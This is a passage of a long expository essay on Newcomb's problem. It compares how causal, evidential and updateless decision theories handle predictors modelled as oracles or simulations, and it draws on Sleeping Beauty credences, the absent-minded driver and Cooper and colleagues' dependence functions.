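The obvious difficulty is the order of events. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* points out that a two-stage game in which the agent moves first contradicts the stipulation that the predictor moves first. Neal's requirement that the agent have ample time to think after the boxes are final makes the contradiction worse, because someone who spends an hour deliberating over sealed boxes isn't moving first in any ordinary sense.

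In the tournament, however, the player who submits the program moves first. A player who accepts CDT will submit a one-boxing program, just as CDT favours committing early to one box. The program runs later, and conditional simulation makes it output what the player would have wanted. This leaves open the old dispute over whether the later choice is rational.

The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* tries to settle the dispute on those terms by proposing that UDT and its relatives are really theories of commitment. An agent resolves permanently to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and needn't claim that the resulting acts are rational in themselves. The post argues that this gives the same practical recommendations. The argument assumes that nobody predicted the agent in enough detail before it made the resolution, which the post's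 author thinks is true of humans. A forecast from the agent's DNA at birth, as in the example from Cooper and colleagues, would violate this assumption.

The post also concedes that a commitment theory still needs an account of what would have happened under a different commitment, for example when the other party is similar but not identical to the agent. The oracle model stipulates the answer wherever the call appears.

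The Stackelberg reading also gives the predictor a motive that Newcomb's problem doesn't mention. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) observes that the predictor in this literature generally follows a fixed rule, such as always simulating the agent and making the best response, rather than playing strategically. One could equally say that the predictor has made the commitment. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) treats a related prediction scheme by the political scientist Steven Brams as a special case of a commitment to respond in a certain way to the other player's action. In Newcomb's problem that commitment is the rule for filling the box, and the agent's best reply is to take one box.

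### Reading a policy instead of an action

The predictor's rule matters once the agent may randomise. In Conitzer's small game, a leader who commits to playing the dominant row with probability 0.49 and the other with probability 0.51 does better than with any fixed action. The follower's best response is still the column the leader prefers, so the leader's expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. This payoff approaches 2.5 as the leader moves closer to even odds.

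The same trick works against a predictor that reads the agent's policy and forecasts the likelier action. An agent that one-boxes with probability 0.51 always finds the million, and expects

0.51 × 1,000,000 + 0.49 × 1,001,000 = $1,000,490.

An agent gains nothing by randomising if the predictor can see how the random choice will come out. Conitzer points out that, in general, committing to a distribution is different from randomising over commitments, because in the latter case the follower sees the result of the draw. The modeller therefore has to decide whether the oracle returns the agent's action or its policy and, if it returns the policy, how the predictor uses it.

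Nozick's rule against randomising and Aaronson's alternative both remove the extra $490. Under Aaronson's rule, an agent that one-boxes with probability p expects $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when p = 1.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, add errors to a policy-reading predictor of this kind. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes and a the predictor's accuracy, from 0.5 to 1. The predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability

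p × (2a − 1) + 0.5 × (2 − 2a).

This is the same as drawing a sample action from the policy, reporting it with probability a, and reporting the other action otherwise. When a = 1, the predictor forecasts one-boxing as often as the agent one-boxes. When a = 0.5, it forecasts each action half the time, whatever the agent's policy.

"Accuracy" now has a slightly different meaning. Even a predictor that reads the policy perfectly will be wrong half the time about an agent with p = 0.5, because the predictor's sample and the agent's action are separate draws.

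The transparent box in the experiment holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing, so the payoffs are 10 and 0 for one-boxing and 11 and 1 for two-boxing. The expected payoff of a policy is

10 × [p × (2a − 1) + 1 − a] + (1 − p).

Raising p changes this at the rate 20a − 11. The best policy is therefore to always one-box when a is above 0.55 and to always two-box when a is below 0.55. Mixing never helps, but it does no harm when a is exactly 0.55.

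| Accuracy (a) | Always one-box | Always two-box | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 6.0 | Two-box |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Any |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 3.5 | One-box |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 2.0 | One-box |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 1.0 | One-box |

The threshold is the one that EDT gives when the large prize is ten times the small one.

The agent in the experiment is infra-Bayesian. It can hold a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and it chooses the policy with the best expected payoff under the least favourable hypothesis. To find this policy, it evaluates each policy in a list of candidates in the environment that the policy would produce. Aryal and colleagues averaged its results over 1,000 episodes and found that it consistently chose the optimal policy and earned the corresponding reward.

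This is conditional simulation with policies in place of actions. The programmers gave the agent the payoff matrix and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and the worst-case rule had no uncertainty to apply to. An ordinary expected-value maximiser with the same model and the same list of policies would have made the same choices. The experiment shows that the method runs and gives the right numbers, but not that an agent could discover the predictor for itself.

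### Agents that learn from rewards

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), earlier work by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, examines what happens when the agent does have to learn. They define a Newcomblike decision process, in which rewards may depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. One of their examples is a self-driving car. Careful driving may work well on a single day, but once other drivers know that a type of car is always careful, they start cutting in front of it.

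In their version of Newcomb's problem the visible prize is 5 and the hidden prize is 10, and the million's stand-in appears with probability p, the agent's own probability of one-boxing. The expected rewards are:

- for the act of one-boxing: 10p
- for the act of two-boxing: 10p + 5
- for the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is p = 1, which earns 10. But whatever the current policy is, the act of two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing.

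Many standard learning algorithms keep a running estimate of how good each action is and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be "strongly ratifiable", meaning that every action it takes is the best available given that the agent is following that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only always two-boxing qualifies, so the agent ends up with 5 instead of 10.

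The result depends on the agent continuing to try both actions. If it eventually stops exploring, its estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking. It can then settle on always one-boxing and may never learn that two-boxing would have yielded 5 more.

The result also depends on the predictor reading the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy, and that this is an ordinary learning environment. With their prizes and 90 percent accuracy, one-boxing pays 9 on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 1 = 6, so the same learner comes to prefer one-boxing. One-boxing is optimal in both cases, but an agent that learns the value of actions finds this policy only when the oracle returns its action rather than its policy.

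Bell and colleagues consider the policy-reading version more realistic for AI systems. An AI can at least act pseudo-randomly, but someone with its source code may be able to predict the probabilities it uses. If the code is too complicated for that, a predictor can estimate them by running the agent many times.

One remedy is to learn the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such learners converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected payoff. The infra-Bayesian agent also compares policies, but it uses a model it already has.

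### Dai's objections

Dai replied to cousin_it's comment by asking what paradoxes the oracle was supposed to prevent. If an ordinary simulator replaced the oracle from the start, a good decision procedure would determine that the world program calls it twice, once inside the simulator and once for real. It would then calculate, without paradox, that "one-box" gives the best result.

cousin_it replied that the oracle keeps less well-designed programs out of infinite recursion and marks the parts of the world program that depend on the agent's choice.

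Neither reason satisfied Dai. He thought a theory of how an AI should decide needn't worry about badly designed programs. As for the marking, he thought no AI could avoid working out what other programs do, despite Rice's theorem. It would have to use fallible methods and handle uncertainty about mathematical facts.

Dai then raised what seems to me the more damaging objection.

If turning the story into a program is difficult, the person who does it may have solved most of the problem before the agent starts. An AI that met Omega in real life would hear a verbal description. How would it know to model the situation with a special kind of oracle?

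cousin_it admitted to being unsure which model an AI should assume from a verbal description, but thought that Yudkowsky had in effect endorsed the oracle. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant a predictor that reasons about the agent's program without fully simulating it. An opaque call can give the right answers for such a predictor, but it hides reasoning that the agent might have been able to check.

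Nozick's case of the unknown father shows how much depends on the person who places the calls. Someone impressed by the correlation between scholarship and the gene might write:

```
gene = (oracle() == "academic")
```

Conditional simulation would then recommend that the son take up baseball. The mistake is to model the gene as if it depended on what the son's decision procedure returns, and nothing in the algorithm could detect this. A modeller could make the same mistake with Neal's statistical predictor. Replacing `table[category]` with `oracle()` changes UDT's usual verdict from two-boxing to one-boxing.

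This isn't a defect in a tournament, since the organiser builds the oracle and knows where it is. But the construction is incomplete as an account of how an agent should reason about an unfamiliar predictor, because it covers only how to choose once the dependence is known. The agent has to find the dependence by other means, such as the proof searches of agents that use a provability oracle.

### Several programs for one description

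A related worry came up on LessWrong in 2010, in a discussion of timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's precursor to theories of this family. A critic pointed out that more than one world program may fit the same story and that they can give different advice. The critic's example had transparent boxes, but the ordinary problem will do. Compare two ways of writing the forecast:

```
prediction = S("boxes")
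prediction = S1("boxes")   # S1: a fixed program, in fact identical to S
```

With the first line, changing what S returns changes the forecast, so the agent one-boxes. With the second, an agent that holds S1 fixed while varying S finds two-boxing $1,000 better, as a causal decision theorist would. The two programs describe the same physical events and pay the same amount for whatever S actually returns. They differ only in what would have happened if S had returned something else. The critic agreed that the first program was right but wanted a principle that explained why, because without one, writing S in both places assumes the conclusion.

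Dai answered that S is a particular piece of code, the agent's own, rather than a variable the modeller may use wherever it seems suitable. A real AI would consider many possible world programs and use its memories and observations to work out which ones contain it. The sample problems skip this step by assuming that Omega has already given the agent good reason to trust the description.

Another participant argued that the world program is part of the problem, not its solution. On this view, a sound theory must treat two translations alike if they agree on the payoff for every possible output of S, and any disagreement means the original story was underspecified. The critic replied that the story specifies all the physical facts, and that the main purpose of a decision theory is to work out what would follow from a different choice. The other participant then objected that the second program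 describes a different situation, because Omega is simulating somebody else if S can differ from S1, and the agent has no choice to make if it can't.

In the tournament, the player can test how the forecast is made by submitting a two-boxing program and seeing whether the forecast changes. If it does, the world program contains an oracle call, and if it doesn't, the forecast comes from a fixed program like S1. Someone facing Omega once can't run this test, and the usual wording of the problem doesn't specify how the prediction is made. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) states the problem in plain English before building any formal model, and that statement mentions only a "highly accurate predictor" that has already predicted the choice, which fits both lines of code.

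## Writing the predictor as a simulation of the agent

An opaque call hides how the forecast comes about. The alternative is to complete the second line of the world program with a call to the agent's own procedure:

```
def world():
    prediction = S("boxes")      # filling call
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = S("boxes")          # collecting call
    return opaque if choice == "one" else opaque + 1000
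```

The filling call to S determines what goes into the opaque box, and the collecting call determines which boxes the agent takes. Both calls must give S the same input. If only the filling call used the input "practice", S could return "one" for that call and "two" for the collecting call, and the agent would get $1,001,000. With the same input, an S that doesn't randomise returns the same output both times, so the program pays either $1,000,000 or $1,000.

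If S randomises, the two calls are separate draws. When S returns "one" with probability p, the program fills the box with probability p, which is the rule that Aaronson's *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005) gives for agents that toss coins. Under that rule, always one-boxing is best.

### A one-player game with imperfect recall

The program can also be drawn as a one-player game, using terms from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). An information set is a group of decision points that the player can't tell apart. A strategy must prescribe the same action, or the same probabilities, at every point in it. A player has perfect recall if they always remember which information sets they have passed through and what they did there. Otherwise the game has imperfect recall. The most extreme kind is absentmindedness, where a single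 play can pass through the same information set twice.

```
filling call
 |
 +-- "one" --> box full ---> collecting call
 |                            +-- "one" --> $1,000,000
 |                            +-- "two" --> $1,001,000
 |
 +-- "two" --> box empty --> collecting call
                              +-- "one" --> $0
                              +-- "two" --> $1,000
```

The collecting call appears twice in the tree because the box may be full or empty by then. S gets the same input at every decision point, so all of them belong to one information set, and every play passes through it twice.

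Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation that doesn't require anyone to have forgotten anything. In it, the "player" is an organisation whose agents have the same interests and follow the same instructions, but act at different times. Two runs of S fit this description, provided that both have the same outcome as their goal.

Piccione and Rubinstein's own example is an absent-minded driver planning his trip home from a bar. Leaving the motorway at the first exit takes him into a disastrous area (payoff 0), leaving at the second takes him home (payoff 4), and driving past both takes him to a motel (payoff 1). At an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has passed another. If he can't randomise, his best plan is never to exit, for a payoff of 1. But when he reaches an exit while following this plan, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second,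 so exiting now seems to be worth 2, and he wants to change his plan although he has learned nothing new.

The conflict remains if he can randomise. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. With this plan he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at any exit his credence that it is the first should be 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he uses this credence to choose a new probability for this exit and any later one, the best value is 1/3 instead of 2/3.

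But suppose he reconsiders only his present action, and assumes that he will follow the plan at any other exit. Then:

- exiting: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- continuing: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equal, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a player never has reason to abandon the best plan if he treats himself at other decision points as a separate person whose behaviour is fixed. This result matters for Newcomb's problem because CDT makes the same assumption about other copies of the agent.

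### The argument that CDT takes one box

A CDT agent looking at the boxes doesn't know which call it is answering. If it is answering the filling call, returning "one" instead of "two" causes the real agent to receive $1,000,000 more. If it is answering the collecting call, returning "one" costs $1,000. Let c be its credence that it is the simulation. The expected gain from one-boxing is

c × 1,000,000 − (1 − c) × 1,000.

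Cooper and colleagues calculate that the expected gain from taking one box instead of two is $499,500 when c, the agent's credence that it is the simulation, is 0.5. The gain is zero when 1,001,000 × c = 1,000, so the break-even credence is 1/1001. An agent that thinks there is even a 0.1 percent chance that it is the simulation should take one box. The threshold depends on the prizes, and rises to 1/11 if the hidden prize is only ten times the visible one.

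The dominance argument for two-boxing no longer applies, because it holds only for the real agent, who does better by two-boxing whatever the simulation did. For the simulation, one-boxing is better whatever the real agent does.

Aaronson and Neal published this argument independently. Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He imagines someone in front of the boxes who counts the letters in some memories of a summer camp, gets 27, and decides to take one box because the number is odd. A choice can depend on any memory in this way, so Aaronson calls the prediction problem "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can reliably solve it can predict everything else about you. On his definition, the predictor must therefore be running a copy of you, and you can't know whether you are that copy. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he writes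 that this is the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, says that he would find the case for taking both boxes convincing if he didn't have to ask how the predictor could be so accurate. Nozick argues that a friend who could see into the opaque box would certainly advise taking both. Neal replies that if you are the predictor's simulation, the friend may not exist, and a friend who understood the situation would advise taking only the opaque box.

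EDT also recommends one box, but its margin depends on the probability a that the real and simulated agents make the same choice. Neal (2026) finds that EDT prefers one-boxing by $999,000 × a, while CDT prefers it by $499,500 for any a. At a = 0.5, the two margins are equal because the agent's choice carries no information about the other copy's choice. As a approaches 1, the EDT margin approaches twice the CDT margin, because EDT also treats the agent's one-boxing as evidence that the other copy one-boxes.

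### A predictor that simulates only on tails

So far there have always been two copies of the agent, which makes a credence of 1/2 natural. Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time. It tosses a fair coin. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box accordingly, and on heads it fills the box at random.

```
def world():
    if coin() == "tails":
        prediction = S("boxes")
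    else:
        prediction = random_choice("one", "two")
    ...
```

A one-boxer finds the million with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75 and a two-boxer with probability 0.25. Judged in advance, one-boxing is therefore worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, as with any predictor that is 75% accurate. The probability that the agent is the simulation remains to be determined.

This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters wake her on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they wake her again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? "Halfers" say 1/2, because she knew she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing. "Thirders" say 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of her awakenings follow heads.

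In a 2006 paper, Neal sides firmly with the thirders and supports their position with a bet. At each awakening, Beauty can accept a bet that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. A halfer who considers each bet separately expects to lose 50 cents and refuses. But someone who always accepts wins $4 on tails, because she bets twice, and loses $3 on heads, so she gains an average of 50 cents per experiment.

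In Newcomb's problem, halfers divide their credence equally between heads and tails, then split the tails half between the two copies that exist on tails. Thirders use generalised thirding, in which the credence for a position is the expected number of copies there divided by the expected total. Here each position has an expected 1/2 copy out of a total of 1.5, so each gets a credence of 1/3.

| | Halfer | Thirder |
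|---|---|---|
| Heads, real agent | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, real agent | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, simulation | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| CDT's margin for one-boxing | $249,250 | $332,667 |

The halfer's margin is 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 1,000, and the thirder's is 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000. Both take one box, but only the thirder's margin agrees with the calculation made in advance. The thirder's margin multiplied by the expected 1.5 copies equals $499,000, which is the difference between $750,000 and $251,000.

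This matters when the prizes are closer together. Suppose the hidden prize is $2,500 and the visible one is still $1,000. In advance, one-boxing is worth $1,875 and two-boxing $1,625. A thirder using CDT expects to gain about $167 by one-boxing, but a halfer's expected gain is 1/4 × 2,500 − 3/4 × 1,000 = −$125, so the halfer takes both boxes. EDT assumes that every copy makes the same choice, and it agrees with the values calculated in advance when it uses the halfer's credences. The table shows how large the hidden prize must be for each combination of decision theory and credences to favour one-boxing.

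| Method | Hidden prize must exceed |
|---|---|
| Best policy in advance | 2 × the visible prize |
| CDT, thirder | 2 × the visible prize |
| CDT, halfer | 3 × the visible prize |
| EDT, halfer | 2 × the visible prize |
| EDT, thirder | 1.5 × the visible prize |

An EDT thirder counts the extra copy twice, once in its credence for tails and again by assuming that both copies choose together.

The halfer's verdict under CDT also depends on how the modeller writes the predictor. Suppose the predictor always simulates the agent instead of tossing a coin, but a careless assistant reverses the answer a quarter of the time. The accuracy is still 75 percent, and the payoffs judged in advance are the same. But there are now always two copies, so halfers and thirders agree that c = 1/2. A simulated agent that one-boxes raises the chance of a full box from 25 to 75 percent, which is worth $500,000.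 CDT's margin is therefore 1/2 × 500,000 − 1/2 × 1,000 = $249,500, and twice this is again $499,000. With the $2,500 prize, the halfer now takes one box, while the thirder takes one box in both versions. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that the policies CDT accepts under generalised thirding don't depend on the choice of simulation model, as long as the models reproduce the same predictor.

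For a modeller who wants to use CDT, this is a practical reason to prefer thirding, whatever the right answer to Sleeping Beauty is.

### Does the simulated agent care about the money?

The argument assumes that the simulation wants the real agent to be rich. But the predictor will presumably switch the simulation off once it has answered. If the simulation cares only about itself, its choice makes no difference to anything it values. The agent should then decide as if it were real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

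Neal's 2006 paper mentions sympathy for the real agent and a plan to give the money to charity as motives. His 2026 paper adds that it would be bizarre for the simulation to be indifferent to the real agent, because it thinks almost exactly like that agent and never knows that it is a simulation. He doubts that such indifference is coherent, because who a person is changes from minute to minute. Someone who cared only about themselves, and not about people who closely resemble them, would therefore have no reason to care about their own future.

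This last point seems too quick, because people ordinarily care about their own future in a way they might not care about a duplicate, and an egoist could refuse to treat the two alike. But the argument works even if the simulation cares very little about the real agent. Suppose the simulation values a dollar for the real agent at a fraction v of a dollar for itself. With c = 1/2, CDT takes one box whenever v × 1,000,000 > 1,000, so v only has to exceed 0.001.

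When the agent is a program, the modeller can specify its goal directly. If S ranks its outputs by what `world()` returns, both calls have the same goal, because `world()` returns only one payoff. Replying to a reader's related worry, Aaronson makes the same assumption about people, that even in a simulated world the goal is to maximise what the real "you" earns.

### What if the simulation has different goals?

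A predictor might run the agent's decision procedure with a different goal. An agent that can inspect its own goals could then tell whether it was real or simulated. If only the real agent wants the million, an agent that wants the million must be real, so c falls to zero and a CDT agent takes both boxes.

The LessWrong primer *Decision Theories* describes a similar case in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A CDT agent defects against a copy that has the same decision theory but a different goal, even if the agent can prove that they will both make the same choice.

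One reply is that an accurate predictor can't change the goal arbitrarily. If it simulated someone who wanted the real agent to stay poor, the simulation would always answer "two", and the predictor would be wrong about every one-boxer. The predictor can change the goal and stay accurate only if the simulated agent still makes the corresponding choice, for example because it wants to maximise its own winnings in a matching game.

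In that case, Cooper and colleagues' extension of CDT can cover the altered copy. It allows an agent to give some credence to being a part of the environment whose action is a translated version of its own. The agent then believes that if it chooses "one", the copy does whatever corresponds to "one" in its own game. But this goes beyond the original argument, which relied on the agent being unable to tell itself from the simulation. An agent that knows its own goals can tell the two apart, so it needs some other reason to identify with the copy.

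### Must the simulation be conscious or exact?

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. Someone who rejects functionalism may think the simulation would be a "zombie", which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. They know they aren't a zombie, so they know they aren't the simulation. Neal thinks this person should treat the predictor like one that uses statistics, and take both boxes.

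Few people can be that certain about consciousness, though, and the break-even credence is low. Someone who assigns probability f to the simulation being conscious, and divides that probability equally between the two copies, has c = f/2. They should take one box if f is above 2/1001, or about 0.2 percent.

Programs raise a different puzzle about how many minds to count. Neal asks whether running an AI and its exact duplicate on two computers, in identical environments, creates two conscious beings or one. If the answer is two, he asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors also contains two. Counting only one being wouldn't hurt the case for one-boxing, because a single being whose choice determines both what the box contains and which boxes are taken gains the full $999,000 by one-boxing.

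Wolfgang, one of Aaronson's readers, objected that a predictor might not need a complete copy of you, because it has to forecast only one choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that you could base this choice on any feeling or memory you liked, so a predictor that can forecast it can forecast your other choices too. Another reader, Cheshire Cat, doubted that people can base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. Aaronson then said that the predictor needs to capture only the aspects of you and your surroundings that might affect the choice, but that this still makes it another instance of you while you are choosing.

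Wolfgang's best reply, partly a joke, was that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether a person knew and accepted it. Such a check might be very accurate, but it wouldn't simulate anyone who could wonder whether they are real.

Small errors matter less, but their source is important. Neal's 2006 paper distinguishes a careless assistant's mistakes, which are unrelated to how the participant thinks, from errors that occur when a participant thinks of one particular argument. In the second case, a participant who has just thought of that argument has reason to believe the prediction is wrong.

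### Does Omega lie to the simulation?

In the LessWrong post *Omega lies*, Stuart Armstrong points out that Omega tells the simulated agent "I have already made my decision" before that is true. He argues that the usual reasoning works only because the simulated agent believes the statement.

CDT has the opposite problem. A CDT agent that completely trusts Omega's statement concludes that it is the real agent, since the statement would be false in a simulation, and takes both boxes. The simulation hears the same statement, draws the same conclusion and also takes both, so the real agent gets $1,000. A CDT agent can one-box only if it has some doubt about the statement.

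One commenter suggested that Omega could instead tell the agent that it is either in a simulation that tests its response or in the real situation, with the prediction already made. This statement is true for both copies, and another commenter noted that a CDT agent that cared about its copies would then get the right answer. Others denied that Omega was lying in the first place. One of them discussed a related problem where Omega reports the result of a coin toss, and argued that the simulated coin really did land that way in the simulated world, so Omega is talking about a different coin. The same defence works for the boxes if the simulated world contains a box that Omega has already filled, but then the agent must remember that "the box" may not be the one that the real agent will open.

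Neal treats this as a question about how the problem is defined. In the standard description, participants know how the game works, including that the predictor has already filled the boxes. Someone who might be a simulation doesn't know that the boxes have been filled. If that disqualifies the case, he says, a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction isn't possible.

### What if the predictor never runs the agent?

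If the predictor reads the choice off the agent's code, it creates no simulated copy that the agent could turn out to be. A commenter on Armstrong's post replied that anyone who predicts a decision perfectly must still be simulating the parts that matter, in compressed form. Another commenter gave the example of a program full of loops and arithmetic that always returns 42. But the compressed form of that program is just "return 42", which is enough for a correct prediction but leaves out all the steps in which an agent could ask whether it was the simulated copy.

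Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent could identify with the prediction anyway. Perhaps whether something counts as a copy should depend only on how it behaves. If the agent is sure that the prediction will match its action, it could treat the prediction as an exact copy and give some credence to being "an entity in Newcomb's Demon's mind", and CDT would again lead it to one-box.

This saves the recommendation by making self-locating belief much stranger. You can meaningfully wonder whether you are a detailed simulation that is having these thoughts, but it is much less clear what it would mean to be a number in somebody's notes. The proposal may still be a useful way to make CDT choose good policies, but it loses the appeal of the original argument, which required only ordinary causation and uncertainty.

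A further comment on *Omega lies* identified the underlying difficulty, which is that a CDT agent needs some way to find copies of itself in the world, and nobody knows how to design one. It is unclear why a simulation should count as a copy when a prediction does not, or whether an imprecise or encrypted simulation would count.

### Setting both calls at once

UDT treats both calls as returning whatever S returns, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. The difference is $999,000, twice what CDT calculates at c = 1/2. CDT considers changing one call while the other stays fixed, and averages over which one it might be. Cooper and colleagues note that an agent that follows the simulation argument can influence either the prediction or the physical choice, but not both. UDT changes both together, so it doesn't need a credence about where it is, a position on Sleeping Beauty or a theory of consciousness.

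UDT still needs to know which parts of the world depend on its output. The same commenter on *Omega lies* hoped that UDT could work this out from the degree of "logical correlation" between itself and other things, without a separate rule about what counts as a copy. Someone objected that this requires a module that nobody has built either. The reply was that any agent needs to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts, for example to decide whether looking for a faster algorithm is worth the effort, so CDT would need this module too, plus a copy-finder. That is a fair advantage for UDT in principle, but nobody has yet turned it into a working program.

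Changing one call at a time can also leave CDT with a bad policy. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes with the majority, where each copy randomises separately and one-boxes with probability p. An agent with credence 3/4 in being a simulation affects the box only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Its expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

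3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − 1/4 × 1,000.

If every other copy always two-boxes, p = 0 and the gain from one-boxing is −$250. No single copy can change the majority, so each has reason to keep two-boxing, and the real agent gets $1,000. Always one-boxing isn't stable, because the gain is also −$250 at p = 1. The gain is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6000, and the larger solution, p ≈ 0.99983, is also the best policy judged in advance. It pays an average of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always one-boxing. UDT chooses this policy by comparing whole policies. A CDT agent that expects to follow it can stay with it, but one that expects to two-box will keep two-boxing.

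## Checking whether simulations can reproduce the predictor

The argument that CDT takes one box assumes that the predictor runs copies of the agent, but problem descriptions rarely mention copies. At most they specify how the forecast varies with the agent's policy. Before using the argument, the modeller has to check whether some arrangement of simulations would reproduce this relationship. Cooper and colleagues work out when such an arrangement exists and which policies CDT then accepts.

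### The dependence function

Their model consists of decision points. Some belong to the agent, and others to things whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin. A dependence function maps each policy the agent might have to the behaviour of one of these things. For an exact copy of the agent, the function returns the agent's own policy.

In Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes one box, and F(p) the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box. The expected payoff, judged in advance, is

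1,000,000 × F(p) + 1,000 × (1 − p).

| Predictor | F(p) |
|---|---|
| Runs one simulation | p |
| Runs one simulation, but an assistant reverses a quarter of the answers | 1/4 + p/2 |
| Consults a table that has nothing to do with this agent | a constant |
| Runs three simulations and follows the majority | 3p² − 2p³ |
| Reads p and fills the box if p is at least 1/2 | 1 if p ≥ 1/2, otherwise 0 |

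Cooper and colleagues do not specify the predictor's mechanism. F represents what the agent believes about the predictor, given its own policy, and that belief may be based on a simulation, a resemblance or a mere correlation.

### Credences and ratifiable policies

Under generalised thirding, the agent's credence in being at a decision point is still the expected number of visits there divided by the expected total number of visits. We calculate both numbers assuming that the agent follows the policy in question. CDT again varies one choice at a time and holds the others fixed. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is best by this test.

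As Piccione and Rubinstein proved, the ex ante optimal policy is always ratifiable if exact copies of the agent make all the choices. To see why, suppose the agent raises p very slightly. This has an effect wherever a copy chooses, in proportion to how often a copy gets there, and generalised thirding weights the decision points in that same proportion. With two actions, therefore,

slope of the payoff judged in advance = expected number of copies × CDT's margin for one-boxing.

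This is why the difference judged in advance was twice CDT's margin when there was one simulation, and so two copies. If the best policy lies between 0 and 1, the slope there is zero, so CDT is indifferent between the two actions and permits randomising. If the best policy is p = 1, the slope there can't be negative, so CDT permits one-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer later showed that the policies CDT permits are exactly those from which no small shift gives a first-order improvement.

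Cooper and colleagues extend this result to any predictor that could be replaced by a device that draws a fixed number of actions from the agent's policy and applies a fixed rule to them. Each draw is a simulation of the agent, so after the replacement, copies of the agent make every choice and the earlier result applies. The ex ante optimal policy is then always among those that CDT accepts.

### When a fixed number of simulations is enough

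Suppose the predictor runs N simulations, and fills the box with probability c(k) if k of them take one box. Then

F(p) = the sum, for k from 0 to N, of c(k) × C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k simulations out of N. This is a polynomial in p and 1 − p, and none of its coefficients is negative, because each c(k) is a probability. The same holds for the probability of leaving the box empty.

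Cooper and colleagues prove a useful converse. If polynomials of degree at most N with non-negative coefficients can express the probability of each forecast, then N simulations can reproduce the predictor exactly. The modeller can write F in the form above and read off the rule. For example, 3p² − 2p³ equals p³ + 3p²(1 − p), so c(2) and c(3) are 1 and the others are 0, which is the majority rule.

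A negative coefficient may mean only that N is too small. For example, with two simulations, F(p) = 1 − 3p(1 − p) is written as p² − p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², and the middle term would require a negative probability. Multiplying this expression by p + (1 − p), which equals 1, gives p³ + (1 − p)³. So three simulations are enough, and the predictor fills the box when all three agree.

A quicker test works for two actions. If F is a polynomial and stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does, some number of simulations will reproduce it. Simulations can also reproduce a constant F, since the predictor can ignore their results.

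The function 4p(1 − p) fails the test because it reaches 1 at p = 1/2. An agent that tosses a fair coin could produce any combination of simulated answers, so a predictor that is certain to fill the box for this agent must fill it after every combination. But then it would also fill the box for an agent that always takes both boxes, and that box should be empty because the function equals 0 for that agent.

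### A twin who wakes twice

The main example in the paper is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two sisters who reason alike. Dorothea decides once whether to cooperate. Theodora decides twice, because a drug erases her memory of the first occasion, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are:

| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
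| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora is thus the more indecisive sister. Even if Dorothea is certain to cooperate, Theodora does so with probability only 5/6 on each occasion.

Expanding F in powers of p and 1 − p gives

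(5/6)p³ + 3 × (5/6)p²(1 − p) + 3 × (1/6)p(1 − p)² + (1/6)(1 − p)³.

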